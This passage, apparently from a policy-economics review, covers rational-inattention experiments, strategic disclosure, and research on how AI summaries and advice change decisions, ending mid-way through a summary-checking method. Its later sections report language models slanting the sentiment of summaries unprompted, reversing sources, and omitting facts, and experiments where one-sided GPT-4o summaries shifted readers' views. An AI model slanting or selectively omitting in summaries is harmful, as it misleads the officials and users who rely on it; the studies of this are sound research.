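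So attention does respond to stakes, which a fixed capacity can't explain, but only weakly. Under the logit rule, someone who was right 67% of the time for a 5% chance of the prize would make less than one mistake in 100,000 rounds for a 95% chance. This comparison is somewhat unfair because an average over people with different attention costs will always seem to respond too slowly. But individuals also respond more slowly than predicted. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons, each of one student's accuracy at two reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the mutual-information model predicts in 66 comparisons and significantly faster in eight.

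One of the cost functions that fit these choices best is mutual information raised to a power of about 4.2. Under this function, absorbing twice as much information takes about 19 times as much effort, so the receiver behaves almost as if capacity were fixed. A well-meaning secretary who withholds papers to improve decisions relies on the receiver to read more when reading becomes more worthwhile. The students did look harder, but not by much, so the gains from filtering are probably smaller than in examples where effort rises in proportion to information.

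The mutual-information cost function also predicts choices poorly in borderline cases. Another 23 students had to say whether more than 50 balls were red, when the true number could be anything from 47 to 54 or, in the widest version, from 41 to 60. A right answer always paid $10, so mutual information predicts the same accuracy in every state, but accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from 50. This supports cost functions such as nested Shannon entropy, under which similar states are harder to tell apart.

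Matějka and McKay's more surprising prediction, that a new option can make an existing one more popular, held up when Dean and Neligh tested it. They offered 28 students a choice between a certain 50 points and a gamble that gave slightly more in one state and less in the other, for example 55 or 40. When the gamble was the better choice, the students took it only 28% of the time, presumably because so small a gain wasn't worth the effort of counting. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that gave 100 points in one state and nothing in the other. This made it worth finding out the state, and the students took the original gamble 56% of the time when it was the better choice. Changing tastes can't explain this, because if they were the cause, a new option could only take choices away from the old ones. In a ministry, a bold option at the end of a submission might get the minister to read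 enough to approve the modest one.

The results were more mixed on whether people stop reading when they already lean strongly one way. In an experiment with 54 students, Dean and Neligh raised the prior probability of one state from 50% to as much as 85%. They used each student's choices at even odds to predict who would stop looking and take the favoured action at the higher priors. Only about 30% of the students predicted to stop did so at each higher prior, compared with between 0% and 13% of those predicted to keep looking. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but a minister who already leans strongly one way may well read more than it predicts.

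Counting balls is an artificial task that people have little practice at. *A check for rational inattention* uses millions of moves from online chess, where time spent on one move leaves less for later ones. Skilled players seem to divide their time about as well as the theory requires. Weak players don't adjust enough when they have little time left, though a simple intervention helps. An experienced minister may therefore fit the theory better than a new one who is short of time.

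### Allowing for the other side's motives

In those experiments, nobody had a reason to mislead the students. Almog and Martin (2024) tested whether receivers pay more attention when someone else has more reason to exploit them. At the University of Hamburg, 238 people played a game in which a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 50 points to a buyer. A product worth 100 always has a price of 50. If the product is worth 50, the seller decides how often to charge 50 instead of 25. Buyers see the price but have to add up 20 numbers within two minutes to learn what the product is worth. A buyer who refuses to buy gets 12.5 points.

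In one version, the seller gets nothing if the buyer refuses the offer. In the other, the seller gets 20 points after a refusal, so overcharging is less risky. The buyer's payoffs are the same in both.

| | Refused seller gets 0 | Refused seller gets 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers charge 50 for a poor product | 44% | 55% |
| Buyers' average guess at this share | 51% | 62% |
| Buyers refuse a good product at 50 | 23% | 18% |
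| Buyers accept a poor product at 50 | 18% | 14% |

When overcharging was less risky, buyers expected more of it and made fewer mistakes of both kinds, which suggests that they checked more carefully. The evidence isn't strong, because mistakes fell by only about five percentage points with controls, and the fall is significant only at the 10% level once the analysis allows for repeated decisions by the same person.

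Models with a mutual information cost again get part of this wrong. They predict that buyers who expect more overcharging will also refuse more of the good products, but these buyers refused fewer. The results fit better with a cost that depends on the reading task and not on the buyer's prior, such as the one Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proposed.

If their payoffs are taken to be just the points they earned, the buyers also violate the condition on actions. When a refused seller got nothing, 42% of the products that buyers refused at a price of 50 were good. Accepting all of them would have earned 21 points on average, compared with 12.5 for refusing. Almog and Martin attribute this to a dislike of unfair deals. The condition holds if overpaying feels at least 15 points worse than the zero points it earns. Other experiments on bargaining make that plausible, but the test is weaker when the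 payoffs are inferred from the same choices it tests. It would be weaker still for a real minister, whose payoffs nobody knows.

Spurlino got a less encouraging result from a game where two players can each study a deal that goes ahead only if both accept it. Players almost entirely ignored how much the other was likely to know, mainly because it was hard to predict. They responded sensibly when they had correct information about the other player's behaviour. If ministers are similar, a note on how the secretary chose the papers may help more than general advice to be careful.

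### True reports that are hard to read

A sender who has to tell the truth can still make it hard to find. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) studied this with 294 people at a Harvard laboratory. Each person played 30 rounds, switching at random between the roles of sender and receiver. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 10 and has to report it truthfully, but can have the computer split it into as many as 20 positive and negative numbers that add up to it. The receiver has a minute to guess the number and earns more for a closer guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess.

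If receivers were suspicious enough, senders would keep their reports simple. A sender with a 10 would report it plainly, so receivers would know that a complicated report meant a 9 or lower. A sender with a 9 would then gain by reporting plainly too, and so on down to 1. Economists call this argument *unraveling*.

Contrary to the unraveling prediction, senders used five or fewer numbers in less than half of their reports. More than 72% of reports contained at least 15 numbers when the secret number was 1 or 2, and more than 72% contained five or fewer when it was 9 or 10. Hiding low and middling numbers in complex reports benefited senders because receivers guessed too high. Receivers still did so in the second half of the session, although they learned the true number after every round. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where senders could stay silent but not complicate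 their reports, this kind of feedback had brought people close to the unraveling prediction.

Rational inattention alone can't explain the high guesses. A receiver who doesn't bother to add up 20 numbers will make mistakes, but should know that a long report usually hides a low number, and so should guess low. Jin and colleagues point to two other causes. About 13% of their subjects thought that complicated reports hid higher numbers than they did, and 34% overestimated how well they had done on a test of adding up 20 numbers.

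Overconfidence matters even for someone who understands the sender perfectly. Suppose a receiver adds up a long report and gets 7, but only 4% of long reports hide a 7. If the receiver's arithmetic is right 70% of the time and the errors fall evenly on the other nine numbers, the chance that the answer really is 7 is

0.04 × 0.7 / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.3/9) = 47%.

A receiver who believes their arithmetic is right 95% of the time puts the chance at 88% and guesses 7. Jin and colleagues found that misunderstanding the sender couldn't explain the high guesses at middling numbers by itself, but could when combined with overconfidence. So a minister who knows that a department hides bad news in long annexes may still put too much trust in a quick reading of one.

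### Showing the best few items

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem closer to the private secretary's, in which the sender has more evidence than they can show. The 414 subjects were students in New York. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow, and it holds balls graded from A to D. If the urn is red, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and the reverse if it is yellow. The sender knows the colour, draws 1, 3, 10 or 50 balls, and can show the receiver at most one ball in some treatments and at most three in others. The receiver then states how likely the urn is to be red, and the sender wants that probability to be as high as possible.

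The more balls the sender has to choose from, the less an A should impress the receiver. The figures below are for a sender who can show only one ball.

| Balls the sender draws | Has an A to show, red urn | Has an A to show, yellow urn | Chance of red after an A | Average grade shown (A = 4, D = 1) | Predicted grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 82% | 2.31 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 60% | 3.63 | 3.83 |
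| 50 | 100% | 99.5% | 50% | 3.61 | 4.00 |

With 50 balls the sender can nearly always find an A, so a rational receiver learns almost nothing from seeing one.

Selection can also make evidence more informative. If the sender can show three balls, a rational receiver learns more when the sender picks them from ten than when the sender has only three. With ten balls, a sender with the red urn can show three As 90% of the time, and one with the yellow urn only 7% of the time. With 50 balls, the sender with the yellow urn can do so 89% of the time, so the receiver learns very little from three As.

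Most senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Those who had no more balls than they could show often hid the bad ones. Those with 10 or 50 balls nearly always showed as many as they could, and chose the best. A minority, who seemed unwilling to deceive, showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, so receivers could have learned more than the theory allows.

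Receivers became more sceptical as the sender's choice widened, so Cao and Sun's assumption that readers make no allowance for selection is too extreme. But receivers weren't sceptical enough, and their guesses were too high in every treatment. Their errors were about the same size whether the sender had hidden bad evidence or picked out good evidence. Picking out good evidence did more damage overall because it was far more common.

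A rule that the secretary must put six papers in the folder would therefore achieve little, since a secretary with forty papers will gladly fill all six places. Farina and colleagues' receivers also knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn, whereas ministers often don't know how many papers the secretary had to choose from. A minister who can't tell whether the six papers came from eight or from four hundred can't know how much to discount them. The secretary could easily print that number on the cover.

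### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Company disclosures can be used to test whether real senders respond to their readers' attention. In *Disclosure and Investor Inattention* (2023), Bertomeu, Hu and Liu argue that a firm's willingness to publish should first rise and then fall as its investors pay more attention. More attention makes it easier to get a message across when investors hardly notice anything, but once they read closely, it makes them better at spotting unfavourable news, so managers prefer to say nothing. Managers' published forecasts follow this pattern. Bertomeu and colleagues measure attention by how much of the firm institutional investors own, and also use events unrelated to the firm that distracted fund managers.

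The prosecutor's report also got better and then worse as information became harder for the judge to process, but for a different reason. The prosecutor fixes the rule for the report in advance, whereas a manager knows the news before deciding whether to publish it. The evidence from firms therefore supports the broad idea that senders respond to attention, but it does not test the persuasion models.

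Complexity was mostly a sign of bad news in Jin and colleagues' experiment, but it isn't always. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, find that the complexity of firms' descriptive disclosures doesn't simply fall as performance improves. They argue that managers sometimes write at length to obscure things and sometimes because they have more to explain, so a minister who treated every long file as an attempt to hide something would misjudge some honest departments.

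Other field evidence casts doubt on how well people choose even among known options. Jin and colleagues cite a study of 23,894 employees at an American firm, most of whom chose a health plan that was worse than another available plan whatever happened to their health. The excess spending equalled 24% of the chosen plans' premiums. A rationally inattentive receiver never picks such an option, but the theory assumes that the receiver already knows the payoff from each option in each state, which the employees may not have worked out. A minister might similarly misunderstand what the options in a submission commit the department to, and reading more about the programme's effectiveness would not correct that.

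None of these studies examined officials reading briefings. The laboratory subjects were mostly students, who had a few dollars at stake and no staff to help them, so the results may not apply to ministers.

### Predictions that these experiments leave open

It seems fairly safe to assume that officials read more closely when more is at stake, but much less safe to assume that they allow fully for the sender's motives, which the persuasion models depend on heavily. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could get at most 60 convictions from 100 defendants because the judge knew exactly how many innocent people would receive a "guilty" report. If the judge thinks that number is only half what it really is, the prosecutor can give the report to all 30 guilty defendants and 60 innocent ones, and she will convict all 90. Only 40 of her verdicts are then right, compared with 70 if there had been no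 investigation. Overly trusting receivers can end up making worse decisions in this way because, unlike rational ones, they don't know when to ignore a report.

None of these experiments tests the main claim of attention management, that withholding information can improve the receiver's decisions. Dean and Neligh varied the stakes, the prior and the possible states, but always let the students see the whole screen. A direct test would need at least three states, as in the budget example. One group would get the full evidence, and another would get a report that sometimes reads "no change" when a change is needed. If the claim is right, the second group should make smaller errors overall.

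These experiments also don't show what senders would do if they could commit to a disclosure rule in advance, because in both disclosure experiments they knew the facts before choosing what to show. This may explain why Jin and colleagues' senders stated good news plainly and buried bad news, whereas Dall'Ara predicts that a sender who sets the rule in advance will report bad results exactly and good ones vaguely. Both patterns could occur, in different offices. None of these experiments tested whether a biased sender becomes more honest when the receiver finds reading harder, which is the most reassuring prediction in the prosecutor example.

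A government department could run some of these tests itself, probably on grant applications or licences, where officials make many similar decisions and later find out which were right. It would write a filtering rule in advance, then choose at random whether officials see the full or the filtered file for each decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of right decisions from 70% to 80%, it would need about 290 decisions in each group.

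## Judging how AI summaries and advice change decisions

An AI system can do much of the private secretary's job by reading the forty papers, reducing them to a page and adding a recommendation. Even if the system has no aim of its own, unlike the prosecutor, and everything on the page is true, the minister may decide worse with the page than without it. Someone who has read a summary may do less research and miss what that research would have turned up. The page may also leave a different impression from the papers. Economists have analysed the first problem mathematically, while most of the evidence on the second comes from experiments with shoppers and internet users.

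### When accurate advice ends an investigation

Chen and colleagues study a receiver who gets advice from an AI system effortlessly, chooses how much further research to do, and then acts. The advice follows a fixed rule, and the receiver knows how reliable it is. Chen and colleagues judge the advice by the quality of the receiver's decisions, without counting the research effort, because the receiver usually bears that effort alone and other people can't easily observe it.

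In the main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient. Leaving the patient untreated gives a payoff of 0, and each nat of information from tests and medical records lowers the doctor's payoff by 1. An AI system can flag every severe case and never raises a false alarm.

| Patient | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment | Treated without the flag | Treated with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
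| Low-risk | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Contraindicated (treatment does harm) | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |
| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without the flag, the doctor investigates every patient to some extent. Decision quality is 0.364 and the attention cost is 0.244, so the net payoff is 0.120. With the flag, the doctor treats the flagged patients and sends everyone else home without a test. Decision quality falls to 0.300, but the attention cost falls to zero, so the net payoff rises to 0.300.

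The flag helps with the severe patients, and the doctor stops treating the few contraindicated patients they had been treating by mistake. Together these gains add 0.069 to decision quality. But the doctor no longer finds any of the low-risk patients who would have benefited from treatment, which subtracts 0.133.

To see why the doctor stops, consider when investigation is worthwhile for someone who would otherwise leave the patient untreated. Under the logit rule, it is worthwhile only if the average of exp(*u*/λ) is above 1, where *u* is the payoff from treatment and λ is the price per nat. Before the flag, this average is

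0.3*e* + 0.6*e*⁻³ + 0.1*e*³ = 2.85.

For an unflagged patient, who is low-risk with probability one third and contraindicated with probability two thirds, it is only

*e*/3 + 2*e*⁻³/3 = 0.94.

Finding severe cases made the investigation worthwhile, and the doctor also found low-risk patients in the process. Once the AI system identifies the severe cases, the remaining benefit of investigating no longer justifies the effort. Chen and colleagues call this *concentrated shutdown*.

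A sender can also cause a shutdown on purpose. In Matysková and Montes's model, the prosecutor gives the judge just enough information to keep her from ordering her own tests. Here, the AI system has no objective of its own, and the doctor responds sensibly to accurate information. The flag more than doubles the doctor's net payoff, so the doctor would be glad to have it. With the saved effort counted in full, the flag does more harm than good only if the decision matters at least 3.8 times as much to everyone affected, including the doctor, as to the doctor alone. This condition seems likely to hold for a serious treatment.

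The result depends on how much research the doctor would have done anyway.

| Price per nat | Decision quality without the flag | Decision quality with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| 1.2 | 0.294 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.300 |

With attention scarcity set at 2, a doctor without the flag investigates so little that only 19% of severe patients get treatment, and the flag helps a lot. At 0.5, the doctor still investigates unflagged patients, though less than without the flag, and the flag does slight harm. A department that tests an AI system on its most overworked staff could therefore get a good result that does not hold for other staff.

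Which patients the AI system identifies also matters. In the next table, the price is still 1, and we assume the system can pick out one group perfectly.

| Group identified | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| None | 0.364 |
| Severe | 0.300 |
| Low-risk | 0.500 |
| Contraindicated | 0.600 |

Identifying the contraindicated patients settles the decision, because the doctor should treat everyone else. Identifying the low-risk patients also works well, even though they gain less from treatment than severe patients do. The remaining patients are then either severe or contraindicated, and the difference matters enough that the doctor keeps testing and finds 70% of the severe cases.

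If a ministry used an AI system to flag excellent grant applications, officials might fund those and reject the rest unread, including many decent ones they would otherwise have found while looking for the best. Flagging ineligible applications instead would make this less likely, because officials would still have to read the others.

### A test for whether advice can do harm

Chen and colleagues give a general condition. Let *G*(μ) be the decision quality that a receiver with belief μ reaches after doing as much research as they find worthwhile. Advice moves the receiver from the prior μ₀ to one of several posteriors μ_y, with probabilities α_y, and these posteriors average to the prior. The advice therefore changes decision quality by

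Σ α_y *G*(μ_y) − *G*(μ₀).

For the severe flag, this is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.364 = −0.064.

The function *G* is *convex* if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If *G* is convex, no advice can lower decision quality at any prior, but if it isn't, advice with only two possible messages lowers decision quality at some prior. Anyone who knows the receiver's payoffs and attention costs can therefore check a whole class of decisions for this risk before choosing an AI system.

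With two states, *G* is always convex. For example, if the minister's attention cost is 0.5 per bit, the minister reads until 80% sure that the programme works or that it doesn't. *G* is therefore flat at 0.8 for beliefs between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, the minister decides without reading, and *G* is higher.

Suppose an AI system gives advice first. If the advice is right 70% of the time, the minister's belief moves to 30% or 70%, and the minister reads on and is still right 80% of the time, so the advice has only saved effort. If the advice is right 90% of the time, the minister acts on it immediately and is right 90% of the time.

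The same argument works for any payoffs and any posterior-separable cost. The payoff from the best action without research is a convex function of the receiver's belief. Research replaces parts of its graph with straight lines between the beliefs at which the receiver stops researching, and the graph stays convex. With three states, the advice can also change which questions are worth investigating, as the severe flag did.

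The result for two states extends one from *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024), which models a person with limited attention who effortlessly receives accurate but sometimes incomplete information from a machine. Chen and colleagues describe this earlier work as showing that machine predictions never lower decision quality when there are two states, two actions and a mutual information cost. The example of the severe flag shows that this can't be assumed for richer problems.

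Even with two states, decisions can improve overall while one kind of mistake becomes more common. Suppose the vaccination programme works only if the vaccine is effective and the clinics can deliver it. Half of such vaccines are effective, and clinics could deliver 40% of those, so 20% of programmes work. With an information cost of 1 per nat, a minister without advice rejects every programme without reading about it and is right 80% of the time.

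Now an AI system checks without error whether the vaccine is effective, but it can't assess the clinics. If the vaccine fails the check, the minister rejects the programme. If it passes, the programme has a 40% chance of working, which is high enough to make reading worthwhile.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 80% | 87% |
| Working programmes rejected, as a share of all programmes | 20% | 10% |
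| Failing programmes extended, as a share of all programmes | 0% | 4% |
| Attention, in nats | 0 | 0.045 |

With the AI system, the minister makes better decisions but reads more and, for the first time, extends some failing programmes. An auditor who counted only mistaken extensions would conclude that the system had done harm, and one who expected it to save time would be disappointed. For this kind of reason, *Human and Machine* examines effort and the type of error separately from accuracy.

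### Attention drawn to a minor category

Advice can also worsen decisions when the receiver keeps investigating but looks for the wrong things. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a clinic that sorts patients into three urgent categories and a routine one. Correctly sorting an urgent patient is worth 30, and correctly sorting a routine patient is worth 5. Routine patients make up 62% of the total, and the rest are split equally among the three urgent categories. Attention carries a very high penalty of 100 per nat.

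Without advice, the clinician never uses the routine category, because the urgent ones are worth so much more. The AI system then divides patients into two groups. The first contains four fifths of the patients, and 70% of them are routine. In the second, only 30% are routine. This information is accurate and useful, and the clinician responds by sending 85% of the first group to the routine category.

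| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients in the right category | 40% | 19% |
| Routine patients in the right category | 0% | 77% |
| All patients in the right category | 15% | 55% |
| Decision quality | 4.594 | 4.567 |
| Attention cost | 0.402 | 0.218 |

Decision quality falls by only about 0.6%, but the share of patients placed in the right category more than triples. A hospital that judged the system by overall accuracy would therefore think it a great success, even though the share of urgent patients placed in the right category roughly halves. Chen and colleagues recommend checking accuracy separately for each category, as well as how the advice changes the follow-up that patients in each category receive.

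They call the mechanism *attention dilution*. The routine category becomes worth considering once the advice makes it more likely, and considering it takes attention away from the urgent ones. For tasks like this, where the receiver has to name the right category, they turn the convexity condition into a formula. Let *J* be the set of categories the receiver already considers, *k* a new one, *w*ᵢ the value of a correct classification in category *i*, and *E*ᵢ = exp(*w*ᵢ/λ). The new category does no damage if

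*w*ₖ*E*ₖ/(*E*ₖ − 1) ≥ [Σ *w*ᵢ*E*ᵢ/(*E*ᵢ − 1)²] / [1 + Σ 1/(*E*ᵢ − 1)],

where both sums run over the categories in *J*. The left side measures what the new category contributes, and the right side measures what it takes from the others. Advice can never do harm if this holds for every *J* and *k* that can occur together.

In the clinic, the left side is 102.5 for the routine category and the right side is 103.7, so the test fails narrowly. If a correct routine classification were worth 8 instead of 5, the left side would be 104.1 and no advice could lower decision quality. The test always succeeds when all categories are equally valuable or when there are only three categories. These results hold for a mutual information cost. They do not cover the doctor's treatment decision, because the doctor chooses between two actions without having to name the patient's condition.

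A correspondence unit does this type of task when it sorts letters to a minister into safety complaints, legal threats, fraud reports and routine requests. If the unit mostly counts how many letters it sorts correctly, it may not notice that its sorting has become less accurate in the categories that matter.

### Better or clearer advice can make matters worse

Making an AI system more informative does not necessarily stop its advice from harming decisions. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever harmful advice exists, one can steadily improve an AI system, from no information to the complete truth, in a way that makes decision quality first fall and then rise.

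In the treatment example, decision quality is 0.364 when the AI system gives no information. If developers make the severe flag available for a randomly chosen half of patients, decision quality falls to 0.332, and extending the flag to all patients lowers it to 0.300. If they then replace the flag with a complete diagnosis for a growing share of patients, decision quality returns to 0.364 only when that share reaches 21%, and it rises to 0.600 when the share reaches 100%. Each version is more informative than the last. A trial that compared only the latest two versions could show an improvement even though both were worse than having no AI system.

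Making advice easier to understand can have the same effect. In an extension of the model, the receiver must also exert effort to interpret the advice. If the severe flag needs no interpretation, the doctor uses it fully and decision quality is 0.300. If the effort of interpreting it exceeds 1 per nat, the doctor does better by ignoring it and examining the patient directly, which brings decision quality back to 0.364.

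When advice is moderately hard to interpret, the receiver may take in only a vague version of it and still do less research because of it. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, decision quality recovers only when the advice becomes so hard to interpret that the receiver goes back to doing research.

Clear summaries can still help, since the same flag was very valuable to the busiest doctor. But a survey in which officials praise an AI summary for being clear and saving time is no evidence about the quality of their decisions. Under a mutual information cost, accurate advice never lowers the receiver's net payoff, so we should expect users to be satisfied even where their decisions get worse. Under other attention costs, users can end up worse off too. Chen and colleagues found an example with a squared-distance cost in which advice lowers both decision quality and the net payoff.

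They recommend that organizations record what people do after receiving AI advice, such as how often they order further tests, open the original records, verify a claim or run another search. A fall in these activities is a warning sign if they used to turn up facts that changed decisions, but it isn't a problem in itself, because saving effort is one purpose of the advice.

### Experiments on slanted summaries

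Some experiments have tested the simpler question of how far an AI summary moves its readers' opinions. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of these results by the language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to mention only the benefits or only the harms. A control group of 396 saw only the results.

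The table shows how far each summary moved opinion in its own direction compared with the control group. All three scales have six points.

| | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use or consume it | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Views on policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The effects on attitudes are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could be enough to change some decisions. Suppose officials' views on a proposal vary as much as the participants' did, the summaries affect officials as much as they affected participants, and half the officials would approve the proposal without a summary. About 60% would approve it after a benefits-only summary and 39% after a harms-only one. If 90% would approve it without a summary, the figures would be 94% and 84%.

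All the information in the summaries was also in the search results. Someone who had absorbed the whole page would have learned nothing from the summaries, and a rational reader who knew how the researchers had produced them would have given them no weight. Participants spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, although the summary added text. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the summary, rather than extra reading, caused the effect. It is also consistent with people reading the summary in place of some of the results.

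Including a summary mattered more than where it appeared on the page. A harms-only summary moved attitudes 0.26 points further at the top of the page than in the middle. For a benefits-only summary, the difference was 0.15 points and not significant on its own. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views. A rule that moved summaries further down the page would therefore remove only part of their influence.

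Participants in this experiment could not click on results or choose what to search for, and they typically finished the study in less than five minutes. Real AI summaries are also rarely as one-sided on a disputed question as the ones tested. The results are therefore better evidence of what a slanted summary could do than of what the average summary does.

### Reading the summary before or after the sources

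Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, looked more closely at the order in which people read AI summaries and customer reviews. They asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Everyone first saw the seller's description of a product. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews before the summary. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

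The researchers edited Amazon's AI summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, both about the same features. The reviews were also either all positive or all negative, so the summary and the reviews sometimes contradicted each other. On average, a summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in its own direction, but the estimates differ greatly between conditions.

| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
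|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive summary | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Negative summaries may have had more effect partly because the seller's description had already given people a favourable opinion, leaving less room for a positive summary to improve it. The reviews, unlike the summaries, had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, people's opinions moved further towards the reviews.

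This is good news for a minister who goes on to read the papers, since the originals can correct a misleading summary. In the experiment, however, everyone had to read both sources. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis that found people who see an AI summary in a Google search are less likely to click on a link. If officials behave similarly, many will never open the papers.

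People were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it had changed their opinions more than the reviews in about 28%. So a department can't find out how much its officials depend on AI summaries just by asking them. Warning officials not to trust AI systems may not help either, because many participants already said they preferred reviews by people.

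### How summaries change the tone of their sources

In both experiments the researchers chose the slant. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often language models introduce a slant without being told to. Across five families of models, 26% of summaries had a different sentiment from the source, and 10% gave noticeably more weight to the beginning of the source than to later parts.

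An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), describes the method in detail for a smaller set of models. The researchers had the models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another language model classified each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. To measure how much the summaries emphasized the beginning of a source, the researchers split each source into thirds and compared the summary's similarity to the first third with its similarity to the middle third.

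Most of the changes were mild. In the interviews, the models usually turned a negative source into a neutral summary or a neutral source into a negative one. In the reviews, they most often turned a positive source into a neutral summary. Only 1.4% to 2.2% of the review summaries were positive when the source was negative.

The best-known result comes from an experiment described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The university says the summaries made customers 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

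The researchers deliberately picked examples in which the summary changed the framing drastically, for instance from negative to positive. The experiment shows that such a change has a large effect on readers. It doesn't show that the average summary raises sales by nearly that much. If only complete reversals mattered, and 2% of summaries contained one, the average effect would be less than one percentage point.

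The models were also small or old by late 2026 standards. UC San Diego lists GPT-3.5-turbo and open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, so the error rates may not apply to a system a department buys now. The department would need to measure that system's error rates on its own papers. The researchers tried 18 ways to reduce the distortions, but none worked for every model and task, and some made the models less reliable in other respects.

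Even a low rate of reversals could matter more for a ministry than for a shopper, who can return bad headphones. If 2% of summaries reversed the meaning of a source, a minister who received summaries of all forty papers would have a 55% chance of seeing at least one reversal, assuming independent errors. Whether a reversal changed the decision would depend on which paper it affected and whether anyone opened the original.

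### What carries over to officials

Officials should be harder to mislead than the participants in these experiments, because they usually know more about the subject, have staff who can check the sources, and may have to defend their decisions in public. None of the experiments tested officials, so there is only indirect evidence of how much difference this makes.

Expertise seems to give partial protection. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, benefits-only summaries had more influence on people who were less familiar with the topic. But familiarity made no clear difference to how harms-only summaries affected attitudes, so knowing a subject may not protect an official from an alarming summary. Participants rated their familiarity after reading the page, which weakens this evidence. Ministers also often decide on subjects they know little about, which is when they depend most on a summary.

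People who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade on several of the measures. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) found that people who knew more about AI were slightly less affected by politically slanted language models. But the models influenced people even when the slant opposed their own party, so strong prior opinions did not fully protect them. Alessa and colleagues cite research in which experts accepted a language model's suggestions with little revision.

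Accountability probably helps by raising the stakes. In the treatment example, doubling all the payoffs has the same effect on behaviour as halving the price of attention, so the loss of decision quality from the severe flag shrinks from 18% to 5%. Real people may gain less, given how weakly Dean and Neligh's students responded to higher rewards. Accountability could also make decisions worse if officials expect more blame for mistakes they make by overruling the AI system than for mistakes they make by following it. The models and experiments in this section don't cover that possibility.

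A common proposal is to show officials the AI advice only after they have studied the case themselves. Wang and colleagues' results support this, since summaries influenced people much less if they had already read the reviews. But it may fail if officials know the advice is coming. In the treatment example, a doctor who expects to see the severe flag at the end of the examination has no more reason to investigate before it than after it. With a mutual information cost, investigating first takes at least as much attention as investigating only the patients whose condition is still uncertain after the flag, which was already not worth the effort.

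Delaying the advice is more likely to work if officials must first write down a provisional decision, with reasons, and if someone later reviews that decision as well as the final one. Officials then have a reason to read the file even though they know advice is coming. The record would also show when the advice changed a decision, more reliably than asking officials whether it did.

Evaluators would still need to find out which decisions were right. Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured changes of opinion, which can be improvements. Chen and colleagues' claim is about decision quality, and testing it requires knowing the true state in each case as well as having a record of what the receiver investigated. Hospitals often learn later whether a treatment was appropriate. A ministry may wait years to learn whether a programme worked, and it may never learn whether the programmes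 it rejected would have worked.

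## Checking a summary for what it leaves out

A department that has to wait years to learn which decisions were right can still check the summaries its officials read. The usual check compares each sentence with the source, which catches invented facts but not omitted ones, because an omission leaves no sentence to compare. A private secretary could pass this check by accurately summarizing only the six most favourable papers out of forty.

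Omissions are also common. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, cite a review of 147 AI-written summaries of hospital charts in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements. In another review, 47% of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4 had omissions and 42% had invented statements.

Official checks may give omissions little weight. Since April 2026, the British Home Office has used an AI system to summarize asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that Home Office specialists score a sample of summaries on five criteria, including whether the summary leaves out the most important facts. A summary can't fail for a bad score on that criterion, only for being factually inconsistent or useless for getting to know the case. Of 203 summaries,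 45 failed.

Asking another AI system to look for omissions is of limited help. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested this on news previews, where a headline and picture can mislead by leaving something out. General models missed many misleading omissions. Models that reason at length caught more, but also flagged many harmless ones.

### Changing a fact in the source

Two methods from November 2026 start from the source instead of the summary. One of them, *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the summary's probability under a language model.

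Suppose the source reports that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The tester changes this to "two thirds" and leaves everything else alone. A language model, which need not be the one that wrote the summary, then reads each version of the source and assigns a probability to every word of the same summary. If the summary has *T* words or word fragments *s*₁ to *s*_T and the source is *X*, its score is

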